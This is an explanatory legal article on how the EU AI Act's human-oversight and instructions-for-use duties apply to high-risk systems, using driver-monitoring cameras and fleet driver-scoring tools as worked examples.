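# Human oversight and instructions for use for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

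## What does the AI Act require for high-risk systems, of whom and from when?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets common rules for selling AI systems in the EU, putting them into service and using them. Its most extensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Under Article 14, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 13, these companies must also give customers instructions for use that cover what the system can do, where it is likely to fail and how to oversee it.

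These duties apply unevenly, for example to driver-monitoring systems, which use a camera and software to detect drowsy or distracted drivers. A system that a carmaker builds into a car comes mainly under vehicle type-approval law, while a cab camera that a haulage company uses to score its employed drivers can come under the AI Act directly.

Neither article is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

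### A product-safety law with wider aims

The Act takes its method from EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer must show before sale that a product meets legal requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part. Manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes their references in its Official Journal. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can check the product and order its correction or withdrawal.

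According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI Act is meant to promote innovation and the uptake of AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law.

The two halves fit together awkwardly. An engineer can test before sale whether a lift door closes on a hand, but no laboratory test can settle whether a hiring tool treats an applicant unfairly, because that depends partly on what the employer does with its ranking. Human oversight is one way to deal with this problem. The supplier prepares the means of control before sale, and the customer's staff use them afterwards.

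### Two routes to high-risk status

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the use its supplier intends for it.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. This applies whether or not the supplier sells the AI separately from the product, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*.

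A "safety component" is a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. The European Union made this definition more precise in the Omnibus because the old wording risked covering systems that had little to do with safety. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it still counts, whatever the supplier calls it.

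Annex I has two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, which include motor vehicles. Instead, the EU is to write corresponding requirements into the separate laws on those products "in due course", in the words of the Omnibus. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

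The use-case route runs through Article 6(2) and Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The European Commission explains in the draft guidelines that Annex III lists particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk merely because it operates in one of these areas. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it by delegated act. Article 6(3) also contains an exemption, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it can show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, for instance that it performs only a narrow procedural task. The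 filter never applies to a system that profiles people.

Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends largely on its "intended purpose". The supplier defines that purpose, but cannot do so with a disclaimer alone. The European Commission would read the instructions for use together with the sales material, the contract terms and the technical documentation. If the terms of service exclude high-risk uses while the advertising promotes them, the system is still high-risk. A supplier also cannot avoid this classification by splitting one system into several modules that look harmless separately. The Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

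### Who carries the duties

The Act divides most of the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity. In the driver-scoring case, the company that sells the cab camera is the provider, the haulage company that installs it is the deployer, and the driver is neither. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places AI systems on the EU market, wherever it is established.

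An organisation can be a deployer without running the software itself. The Commission addressed this in its final guidelines on a different part of the Act, the transparency duties in Article 50, published in November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission looks at who takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, which does not necessarily require technical control. On that reading, a haulage company whose cameras run entirely on the vendor's servers is still a deployer if it decides whether and how to use them.

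Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a haulier might take on these duties if it bought a camera for insurance evidence and then reworked it to rank drivers for dismissal. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must help the new provider, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

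### The requirements

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act contains the requirements for the system itself, in eight articles:

- Article 8: the system must comply with all the requirements in the section, in the light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management system throughout the system's life, covering both intended use and foreseeable misuse.
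- Article 10: the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria.
- Article 11: the provider must draw up technical documentation from which authorities can assess compliance.
- Article 12: the system must be able to record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13: the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and must come with instructions for use.
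- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15: the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The articles depend on one another, and the instructions for use connect most of them. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must include the accuracy the provider measured under Article 15, the foreseeable risks it has to address under Article 9, the oversight measures under Article 14 and, where relevant, a description of how to collect and read the logs under Article 12. An overseer at a haulage company will probably never see the provider's risk file and will learn about the camera's error rate largely from the instructions, so flaws in the instructions also weaken oversight.

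Under Article 14(2), as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight serves to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the other requirements. For example, a provider's distraction detector may be trained on good data and properly tested but still sometimes mistake a glance at the mirror for a glance at a phone, and the overseer has to deal with that remaining error. The words "in particular" mean that oversight may also deal with other risks, but it does not replace the other requirements, and a manager's review of the results does not make a detector that fails Article 15 lawful.

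### Oversight is different from approving every decision

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand and monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It does not generally require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each output before it takes effect, though people often equate human oversight with this.

The last paragraph of Article 14 supports this reading. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and bars the deployer from acting on any match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. (Union or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.) The paragraph describes this check as "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures. If Article 14 already required a person to approve every decision, the check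 would add little beyond the second person.

This does not rule out a human in the loop. Oversight has to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and in some settings review before action may be the only measure that works. In driver monitoring, for example, a manager can review a warning letter based on a month of distraction scores before it is sent. An alarm meant to wake a drowsy driver has to sound without prior approval, but someone can notice that it keeps going off at the wrong moment and have it fixed.

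### A human decision-maker does not take a system out of the class

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission says that suppliers cannot avoid the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems by leaving the final decision to a person. It reasons that classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Involving a person does not change that purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". High-risk systems must have human oversight, so it would be odd if having it made them no longer high-risk.

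The Commission gives human involvement a limited role, and only within the filter. A provider may use what people do to show that the AI's own task is narrowly procedural, merely preparatory, or an improvement to work that a person has already completed, but adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) puts the point more softly for employers. It treats the system's actual influence on employment decisions as the key consideration and says that a formal final decision by a human "will not necessarily" keep the system out of the high-risk class. This is closer to the logic of the filter than to the Commission's general rule, under which the intended purpose comes first.

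A provider could dispute the Commission's reading. Article 6(3) refers to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of decisions, and the provider could argue that a manager who examines every case afresh removes that influence. The Commission's reading seems better, because the provider must classify the system before sale, when it cannot know how carefully any manager will examine cases. But the Commission's draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

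The Commission's guidelines on when AI systems are high-risk also appear to be still in draft. The deadline was 2 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The Commission missed it, partly because officials wanted more time to provide legal certainty. The consultation closed on 23 June, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), and The Legal 500 still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November 2026. The Commission is also due to issue separate guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which will matter more for the content of oversight.

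### The new dates, and what the Omnibus left alone

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 on the use-case route and from 2 August 2027 on the product route. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers then split the AI proposals from a larger package on digital law and sped up their passage so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

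| Route to high-risk status | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use (Article 6(2), Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulated product (Article 6(1), Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union says it delayed the duties because the standards, common specifications and guidance that providers were to rely on were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. It also says that applying the duties on the original date would have raised costs more than was justified. The new dates are fixed. As The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, they do not depend on the publication of standards, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. Other parts of the Act already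 apply, including the bans on certain practices since February 2025 and most of the transparency duties in Article 50 since August 2026.

The Omnibus did not change Article 13 or Article 14. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which reflects the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks amended passages and shows none in either article. The Omnibus amended only two of the eight articles, Article 10 on data and Article 11 on technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies could already supply that documentation in a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that size class.

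A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where Articles 9 to 15 may apply in a more limited way to AI on the product route. This is allowed only where a Section A product law already gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. For a medical-device maker, device law could therefore replace part of Article 14. The Commission cannot limit the requirements in this way for systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III.

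Older systems are a larger gap. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, this rule covers the type and model, not each unit. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a driver-scoring camera in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 13 or 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Systems for private employers have no such deadline, which gives vendors a reason to launch early and makes the meaning of "significant" change important for any product that receives regular software updates.

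## Which driver monitoring systems do these duties cover?

The two routes to high-risk status can lead to different rules for two lorries with the same camera and software, if one system is used to wake drowsy drivers and the other to rank drivers for their employer.

These duties cover driver monitoring software only if it is an AI system. Article 3(1), as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A detector that learned from images to recognise closing eyes meets this definition. A dashboard light that comes on after two hours to suggest a break probably doesn't, because it only measures time.

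### Built-in monitoring as a safety component

A carmaker's drowsiness detector is high-risk under the product route if it is a safety component of the car and the car must undergo third-party conformity assessment.

The detector fairly clearly meets the first condition. The European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6(1) list detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as an example of a safety function. A system that sounds an alarm when it detects that the driver's eyes are closing does this. Some systems then stop the car if the driver doesn't respond, and the Commission also counts triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions as a safety function.

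Sales material helps to define the intended purpose, so a carmaker would find it difficult to avoid this result by describing the detector as a comfort feature if its brochure also promised fewer accidents. The definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission gives the example of lane assistance, which is a safety component if it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision, even if the provider intends it to improve the user's experience. By the same logic, a monitoring system that can brake the car is a safety component, because it might brake for no reason on a motorway.

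The second limb is a weaker fit for a system that only sounds an alarm. If the alarm fails, a drowsy driver is arguably no worse off than in a car without one, unless the driver has come to rely on it. But the Commission counts false negatives as failures and treats causing a product to remain in an unsafe state as endangerment. The alarm qualifies under the first limb anyway if its purpose is to prevent accidents.

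Whether an AI system is a safety component depends on its purpose. A system that uses a cabin camera only to recognise the driver and adjust the seat is normally not one.

It is harder to establish that driver monitoring systems meet the condition of third-party assessment. The European Commission explains this condition using the "modules" of general EU product law. These are procedures, and in most of them a notified body checks the design, the production or both. Cars instead go through type-approval, in which a national authority certifies a type of vehicle before sale. The Commission's draft does not discuss whether type-approval counts as third-party assessment.

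Type-approval probably counts as third-party assessment. The Commission says the decisive factor is whether the law subjects the product to enhanced scrutiny before sale because of its possible impact on public interests, and it accepts mechanisms equivalent to third-party assessment. The national authority that grants type-approval is at least as independent of the carmaker as a notified body would be. And if type-approval did not count, listing vehicle law in Annex I would have had little point.

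### Why the high-risk label brings so few duties

Built-in driver monitoring is therefore probably high-risk, but Articles 13 and 14 do not bind the carmaker directly. This is because Article 2(2) limits how the Act applies to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and relate to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include vehicle law.

Under the original Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied to these systems. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the list to Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112. The Commission's draft guidelines predate this change and give the old list.

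None of the added provisions requires carmakers to design their systems for human oversight or to write instructions under Article 13. Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of these systems to see whether they would meet Articles 8 to 15, but the developer must first agree a testing plan with the competent authority. Article 110 concerns collective actions by consumers, and Article 111 contains the transitional rules for older systems. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, apply only once vehicle law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

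The high-risk label still matters a little because it identifies the systems for which EU lawmakers expect equivalent rules in vehicle law. Until those rules exist, built-in monitoring has to meet only the technical requirements of vehicle law.

### What "taken into account" means

Articles 102 to 109 are meant to carry the Act's requirements into the separate product laws, and two of them concern cars. According to the European Commission's *Article 107*, the first adds a paragraph to Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on vehicle type-approval. Under that paragraph, when the Commission adopts delegated acts (secondary rules made under a power in the main law) about AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account".

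The European Commission's *Article 109* makes a parallel change to Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which sets safety requirements for vehicles. The change uses the same phrase but applies to implementing acts, another kind of secondary rule, as the fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* shows. Both provisions have applied since 27 July 2026.

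These provisions bind the Commission, not carmakers. They apply only when the Commission uses the power they refer to, so they do not change existing technical rules or set a deadline for new ones.

The Omnibus sets a stronger duty for machinery than for vehicles. The delegated acts required for machinery must ensure, by a fixed date, that the relevant requirements "are reflected". They must also cover the AI Act's rules on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For vehicles, the Commission has to consider only Articles 8 to 15. It cannot ignore human oversight, but it could conclude that a driver needs something different from what Article 14 describes.

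The European Union uses the weaker phrase for several sectors. It appears in Article 103, on agricultural and forestry vehicles (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XIII*), and the Omnibus adds it to more articles of the civil aviation law. According to the recital on aviation, the Commission should consider the sector's technical and regulatory features and not interfere with its existing authorities and procedures. If the same approach holds for cars, Article 14 would apply to carmakers only after the Commission had adapted it to type-approval.

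Article 109 also seems not to cover drowsiness and distraction warnings, the systems that most drivers know. It covers only implementing acts under Article 11 of Regulation 2019/2144, which deals with automated vehicles, including systems that check whether the driver is available to take over. The Commission set the current technical rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings in delegated regulations, so it could revise them without triggering Article 109.

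### A private car has no deployer

Articles 13 and 14 would not fit a private car even if the Commission copied them into vehicle law word for word. They are written for systems with a deployer who stands between the provider and the people affected, reads the instructions, and chooses someone to oversee the system.

A private driver is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, exempts people who use AI in this way from deployer obligations. The system in a private car therefore has a provider, but nobody has a duty to read the instructions, train an overseer or watch for faults. The driver has to interpret the alarm, possibly while drowsy.

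Unlike the private driver, a self-employed taxi driver in the same model of car meets the definition of a deployer, because she uses the system professionally. But Article 2(2) also excludes the deployer's duties in Article 26, so in practice she has no more duties under the Act than the private driver.

### Fatigue, distraction and emotion

Driver monitoring could also be high-risk because of how it is used. Point 1(c) of Annex III covers emotion recognition, which Article 3(39) defines as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Facial images can be biometric data, so a camera that analyses a driver's face might seem to qualify.

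Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. It does not mention distraction, but it also excludes the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements, unless the system uses them to infer emotions or intentions. A glance at a phone is a movement of the eyes and head, so detecting one should be excluded on the same condition.

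The exclusion does not apply if the software infers a mood. The European Commission would not exclude a system that finds a person is showing "an angry attitude", and it treats a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood as high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. A carmaker might add a feature that detects frustration in the driver's face and plays calming music. If the feature is purely for comfort, it is not a safety component, so Article 2(2) does not cover it. The carmaker could then owe the full set of high-risk duties for this feature but almost none for the drowsiness alarm.

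In its draft guidelines on Annex III, the European Commission describes a driver monitoring system that tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze to detect drowsiness, sleep or sudden health problems. The system then warns the driver, or takes control and brings the vehicle safely to a stop. The Commission writes that such systems "are not considered high-risk AI systems", because emotions and intentions do not include pain or fatigue.

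This sentence excludes built-in monitoring only from point 1(c), although read alone it suggests that such monitoring is never high-risk. The example appears in a list of systems that fall outside that point, and the reason given concerns only emotion recognition, not whether the system is a safety component. The Commission notes elsewhere that a system outside the critical infrastructure part of Annex III can still be high-risk under Article 6(1).

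The system in the example would very likely meet the safety-component test because it detects dangerous situations and can trigger a safe stop. Both functions are on the Commission's list in the draft on Article 6(1). The sentence is best read as "not high-risk under point 1(c)", and the Commission could avoid the confusion by saying so in the final version.

### A retrofitted camera that only warns the driver

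A motorist or haulier can also buy a camera and fix it to the dashboard. Suppose the camera sends no data to anyone and beeps when the driver looks away from the road for too long.

A camera sold separately can still fall under Article 6(1), and the European Commission specifically mentions add-ons. It is less clear whether a camera fitted after the vehicle's approval counts as part of the vehicle. If it does, the camera may be a high-risk safety component, but Article 2(2) then exempts it from nearly all the duties, as it does a built-in system.

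If the camera is a separate product with a wireless connection, it would normally come under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is in Section A of Annex I, where Articles 13 and 14 do apply. However, the Commission notes that manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without a notified body. Under Article 6(1c), added by the Omnibus, a third-party assessment also does not count towards high-risk classification if the law requires it solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. So the camera would usually not be high-risk as radio equipment either.

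Under either reading, the camera's maker does not normally have to meet Articles 13 and 14. This also holds for work vehicles, as long as only the driver receives the warnings. In its draft on Annex III, the European Commission excludes systems that help workers with their tasks, provided they flag problems only to the worker and are not designed to pressure workers to produce more.

### Scoring employed drivers

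The fleet scoring tool works differently because managers receive a score for each driver. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for any of these purposes:

- to make decisions that affect the terms of a work relationship, promotion or termination
- to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics
- to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work

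The last of these fits the tool best. The European Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as alternatives, so a system need only do one of them systematically. The score need not affect pay or working time. The Commission also counts compliance with workplace rules as behaviour, and a haulier's ban on using phones while driving is such a rule.

The tool may also meet the other parts of point 4(b). A manager might dismiss drivers largely because of their scores. The Commission counts this as use of AI "to make decisions" if the manager relies significantly on the output, even though a person formally decides. Dispatch software might also give the best routes to the drivers with the best scores. The Commission considers a similar system high-risk. In its example, a retail or logistics company uses software that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts, then gives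 the most important shifts to those at the top.

A haulier cannot avoid point 4(b) by using self-employed drivers. The European Commission interprets "work-related relationships" to include freelancers, platform workers and other self-employed people in a position comparable to employees. The exemption in Article 6(3) is also unlikely to help the provider, since it does not cover systems that profile people. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's reliability or behaviour, which is how a distraction score works.

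### When is monitoring only about safety?

Vendors of fleet cameras will probably argue that their products exist to prevent crashes. The argument has some support, because the European Commission would leave out systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for medical and safety reasons or to protect property. It makes the same distinction for physiological measurements, so a system that measures fatigue may be high-risk if the employer uses the results to monitor or evaluate performance, but not if the employer uses them purely for medical or safety reasons.

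This exclusion does not seem to require that only the driver sees the output. Suppose a camera alerts a dispatcher that a driver is falling asleep, the dispatcher phones the driver, and the company does nothing else with the alert. The employer receives information about a worker, but uses it only to prevent an accident.

A score is harder to defend on this basis. A monthly ranking compares drivers with each other rather than alerting one who is falling asleep. Using scores to decide who should receive safety training still involves evaluating drivers' behaviour, even though a vendor could argue that managers need the scores to reduce distraction and prevent crashes. If the score also feeds into appraisals, bonuses or warnings, the purpose is no longer exclusively safety. The Commission's wording is less clear about a tool that managers use only for coaching. Its vendor would at least need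 to keep the scores out of personnel decisions, and could not advertise the tool as a way to reward the best drivers.

### The ban on inferring workers' emotions

Some fleet tools could be unlawful, because Article 5(1)(f) already prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for their employer or organisation, so the term includes a lorry cab. The Commission also says that a banned system remains prohibited even if it fits the description of a high-risk use, and that no safeguards can make it lawful.

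The ban does not cover detecting fatigue, since fatigue is not an emotion. It does apply if a haulier marks drivers down for a bad attitude using a camera that infers anger. If the provider intends the camera to detect rage at the wheel and prevent a crash, the safety exception may allow it. The camera would still be an emotion recognition system under point 1(c), and the provider might have to meet the high-risk requirements.

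### Built-in monitoring in a company vehicle

A company that uses a car with built-in monitoring is a deployer, but this changes little if the system only warns the driver, because Article 2(2) excludes the deployer's duties. Data protection law and any national rules on monitoring workers still apply.

It is harder to tell which duties apply if the carmaker also offers a service that sends distraction events to the fleet manager and turns them into scores. The system is then probably high-risk both as a safety component under Article 6(1) and as a management tool under point 4(b). Under Article 2(2), "only" a short list of provisions applies to the first kind of system. The carmaker could argue that this limit covers the whole system, including the scores. A vendor of retrofitted cameras could try the same argument if its product combines scoring with a drowsiness alarm.

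The wording partly supports the argument, but there are good reasons to reject it. Article 2(2) concerns systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1), whereas systems under point 4(b) are classified under Article 6(2). The exclusion makes sense because vehicle law already deals with vehicle safety, but type-approval is not designed to check whether an employer evaluates drivers fairly. Read literally, Article 2(2) would also disapply the bans in Article 5, so a vendor could make a banned mood detector lawful by adding a drowsiness alarm.

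The Omnibus amended Article 43(3) to specify which conformity assessment procedure applies when a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III. This shows that lawmakers expected some systems to be high-risk on both routes, but the amendment has no equivalent rule for Section B. The better view is that Articles 13 and 14 apply to the scoring function, although the point remains open until the Commission or the Court of Justice addresses it.

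The table applies this analysis to four cases. It assumes that the systems detect only fatigue and distraction, and do not infer emotions.

| Case | High-risk as a safety component? | High-risk under Annex III? | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply directly? | Who is the deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in monitoring in a private car | Probably | No | No, because of Article 2(2) | Nobody |
| The same system in a company vehicle | Probably | Only if the provider also intends it for managing or evaluating drivers | Not for warnings; probably for scores | The company |
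| Retrofitted camera that only warns the driver | Unclear | No | Normally no | Nobody in a private car; the company in a work vehicle |
| Fleet scoring tool | Unclear if it also warns the driver | Yes, under point 4(b) | Yes, from 2 December 2027, unless Article 2(2) excludes a combined system | The haulage company |

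## What must a provider build so that people can oversee the system?

From 2 December 2027, a company that puts a new fleet scoring tool on the EU market will have to meet Article 14, unless Article 2(2) exempts the product. The article's five paragraphs set out the provider's duties, which concern what the product lets a person see and do.

### Designing for oversight

Paragraph 1, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires providers to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". These tools are the screens, alerts and controls that people use to monitor and change the system's behaviour. The duty applies to the product itself, so if a scoring tool shows managers only a final number, the provider cannot make up for that by telling them in the manual to check it.

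Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined the Commission's original proposal by asking who oversees what, and when. The final text requires oversight during use, so a design review before sale does not count as oversight under Article 14. The deployer chooses the overseer, so the provider has to design for that person without knowing who it will be.

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The provider has the most influence over comprehension, but software also affects authority. A safety manager whose account lacks permission to delete a false flag cannot correct it, even if her job description gives her that authority.

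*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off, familiar from older research on automation, between relying too much on the system and doing everything oneself. A manager whose interface shows only a ranking of drivers will tend to accept it, but one who has to watch every hour of video to check the ranking gains nothing from the tool.

### The risks that oversight addresses

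The provider uses its risk management system under Article 9 to find the remaining risks that paragraph 2 singles out. Under the same article, the provider should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Human oversight is one of these controls, so a provider should be able to name the risk that each oversight measure addresses.

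*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a consensus paper from a Dagstuhl research seminar, likewise treats oversight as one safety layer within a larger risk management system, because oversight cannot address every risk. According to Leiden University, Fink considers people poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but able to give affected individuals a hearing, which is a reason to choose carefully which risks to leave to people. For the scoring tool, this suggests dealing with accuracy mainly by training and testing the detector, so that the overseer can concentrate on questions such as whether a driver looked away because a cyclist had appeared beside the lorry.

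Oversight also has to address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. Suppose a vendor sells its driver-scoring tool for coaching. A manager who has to cut staff could easily sort the drivers by score and dismiss the bottom five. That manager is probably also the system's overseer, so a control that relies on the manager's judgement would not help. The vendor could leave out the ranking function, or give a safety officer a separate account that shows who has exported scores.

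### Built in, or left to the customer

Under paragraph 3, a provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to put in place, or do both. It must identify both kinds of measure before sale, so it cannot leave deployers to work out how to oversee the system.

The words "when technically feasible" apply only to built-in measures. They mean at least that a provider does not have to build something technically impossible. Read together with the order of preference in Article 9, they also suggest that a provider should not rely on an instruction where it could have built a control. But paragraph 3 allows "either one or both", so it does not strictly rank built-in measures above the others. For the scoring tool, attaching a video clip to each flag is clearly feasible because the camera already records video.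 The haulier has to give the reviewer a free hour on Monday morning to watch the clips, because software cannot provide that time.

Built-in measures have a practical advantage. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act only weakly obliges deployers to carry out the measures that a provider identifies for them. If they are right, a built-in control will reach every customer, including those that never set up a review procedure the provider recommended.

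The measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that suggests which drivers need training requires less oversight than one that reassigns their routes automatically. Oversight can sometimes examine overall results instead of individual cases. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the results as a whole stay within a defined level of parity. A fleet manager could check whether the camera flags drivers with glasses more often than other drivers. This check alone would not be enough if a driver could lose their job over a single score.

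### Controls for a fleet scoring tool

Suppose the camera flags every glance away from the road that lasts longer than two seconds, and every phone it detects in the driver's hand. The software turns the flags into a weekly score from 0 to 100, which the haulier uses for bonuses and warnings. The provider could derive its oversight measures from the risks as follows:

| Risk | Measure | Who puts it in place |
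|---|---|---|
| The detector confuses a glance at the mirror with a glance at a phone | A short video clip with each flag | Provider |
| A manager treats a doubtful flag as certain | A display of the system's confidence in each flag | Provider |
| A wrong score affects a bonus before anyone has checked it | A delay during which a reviewer and the driver can see the flags, but the manager cannot yet see the score | Provider builds it; haulier appoints the reviewer |
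| An error remains in the records after someone has found it | A one-step reversal that removes the flag and recalculates everything based on it | Provider |
| A faulty update affects hundreds of drivers at once | A way to suspend scoring for one driver, one camera model or the whole fleet | Provider builds it; haulier decides who may use it |

Oversight measures can create new risks. Video clips help a reviewer find errors, but they also let an employer watch drivers in their cabs. The provider could limit each clip to a few seconds around the flag, restrict access to the reviewer and the driver, and delete the clips once the period for objections has passed.

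These measures give the overseer the five abilities listed in paragraph 4. The provider must supply the system so that the overseer can exercise them, "as appropriate and proportionate".

### Understanding and monitoring the system

The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". *Human Oversight*, engineering guidance from the appliedAI Institute, distinguishes making the system observable, for example through dashboard warnings, from making sure the overseer is informed.

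A useful dashboard for the scoring tool would show flags per hour of driving, broken down by camera model, software version and time of day, and the share of flags that reviewers overturned. If night-time flags doubled after an update, the overseer would notice and could look at some of the clips. A token version would have a green light labelled "system normal" that showed only that the cameras had power.

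Sometimes the provider does not fully understand the system either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software built on other companies' general-purpose AI models. It finds that when a model's developer discloses too little, the software provider may be unable to collect evidence of compliance, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the system. A camera vendor that licenses an image-recognition model from another company could face the same problem, and would need to agree on access to test results before signing.

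### Staying aware of automation bias

The overseer must be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. This matters especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for a person's decision, as the scoring tool does. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find it odd that the Act names no other bias, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when it is more accurate.

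Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a mere duty to notify. A vendor could show managers a banner with a warning that AI makes mistakes, and most managers would soon stop reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. They point to proposals for reducing implicit bias in courts, such as prompts in the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of decisions that can reveal a pattern.

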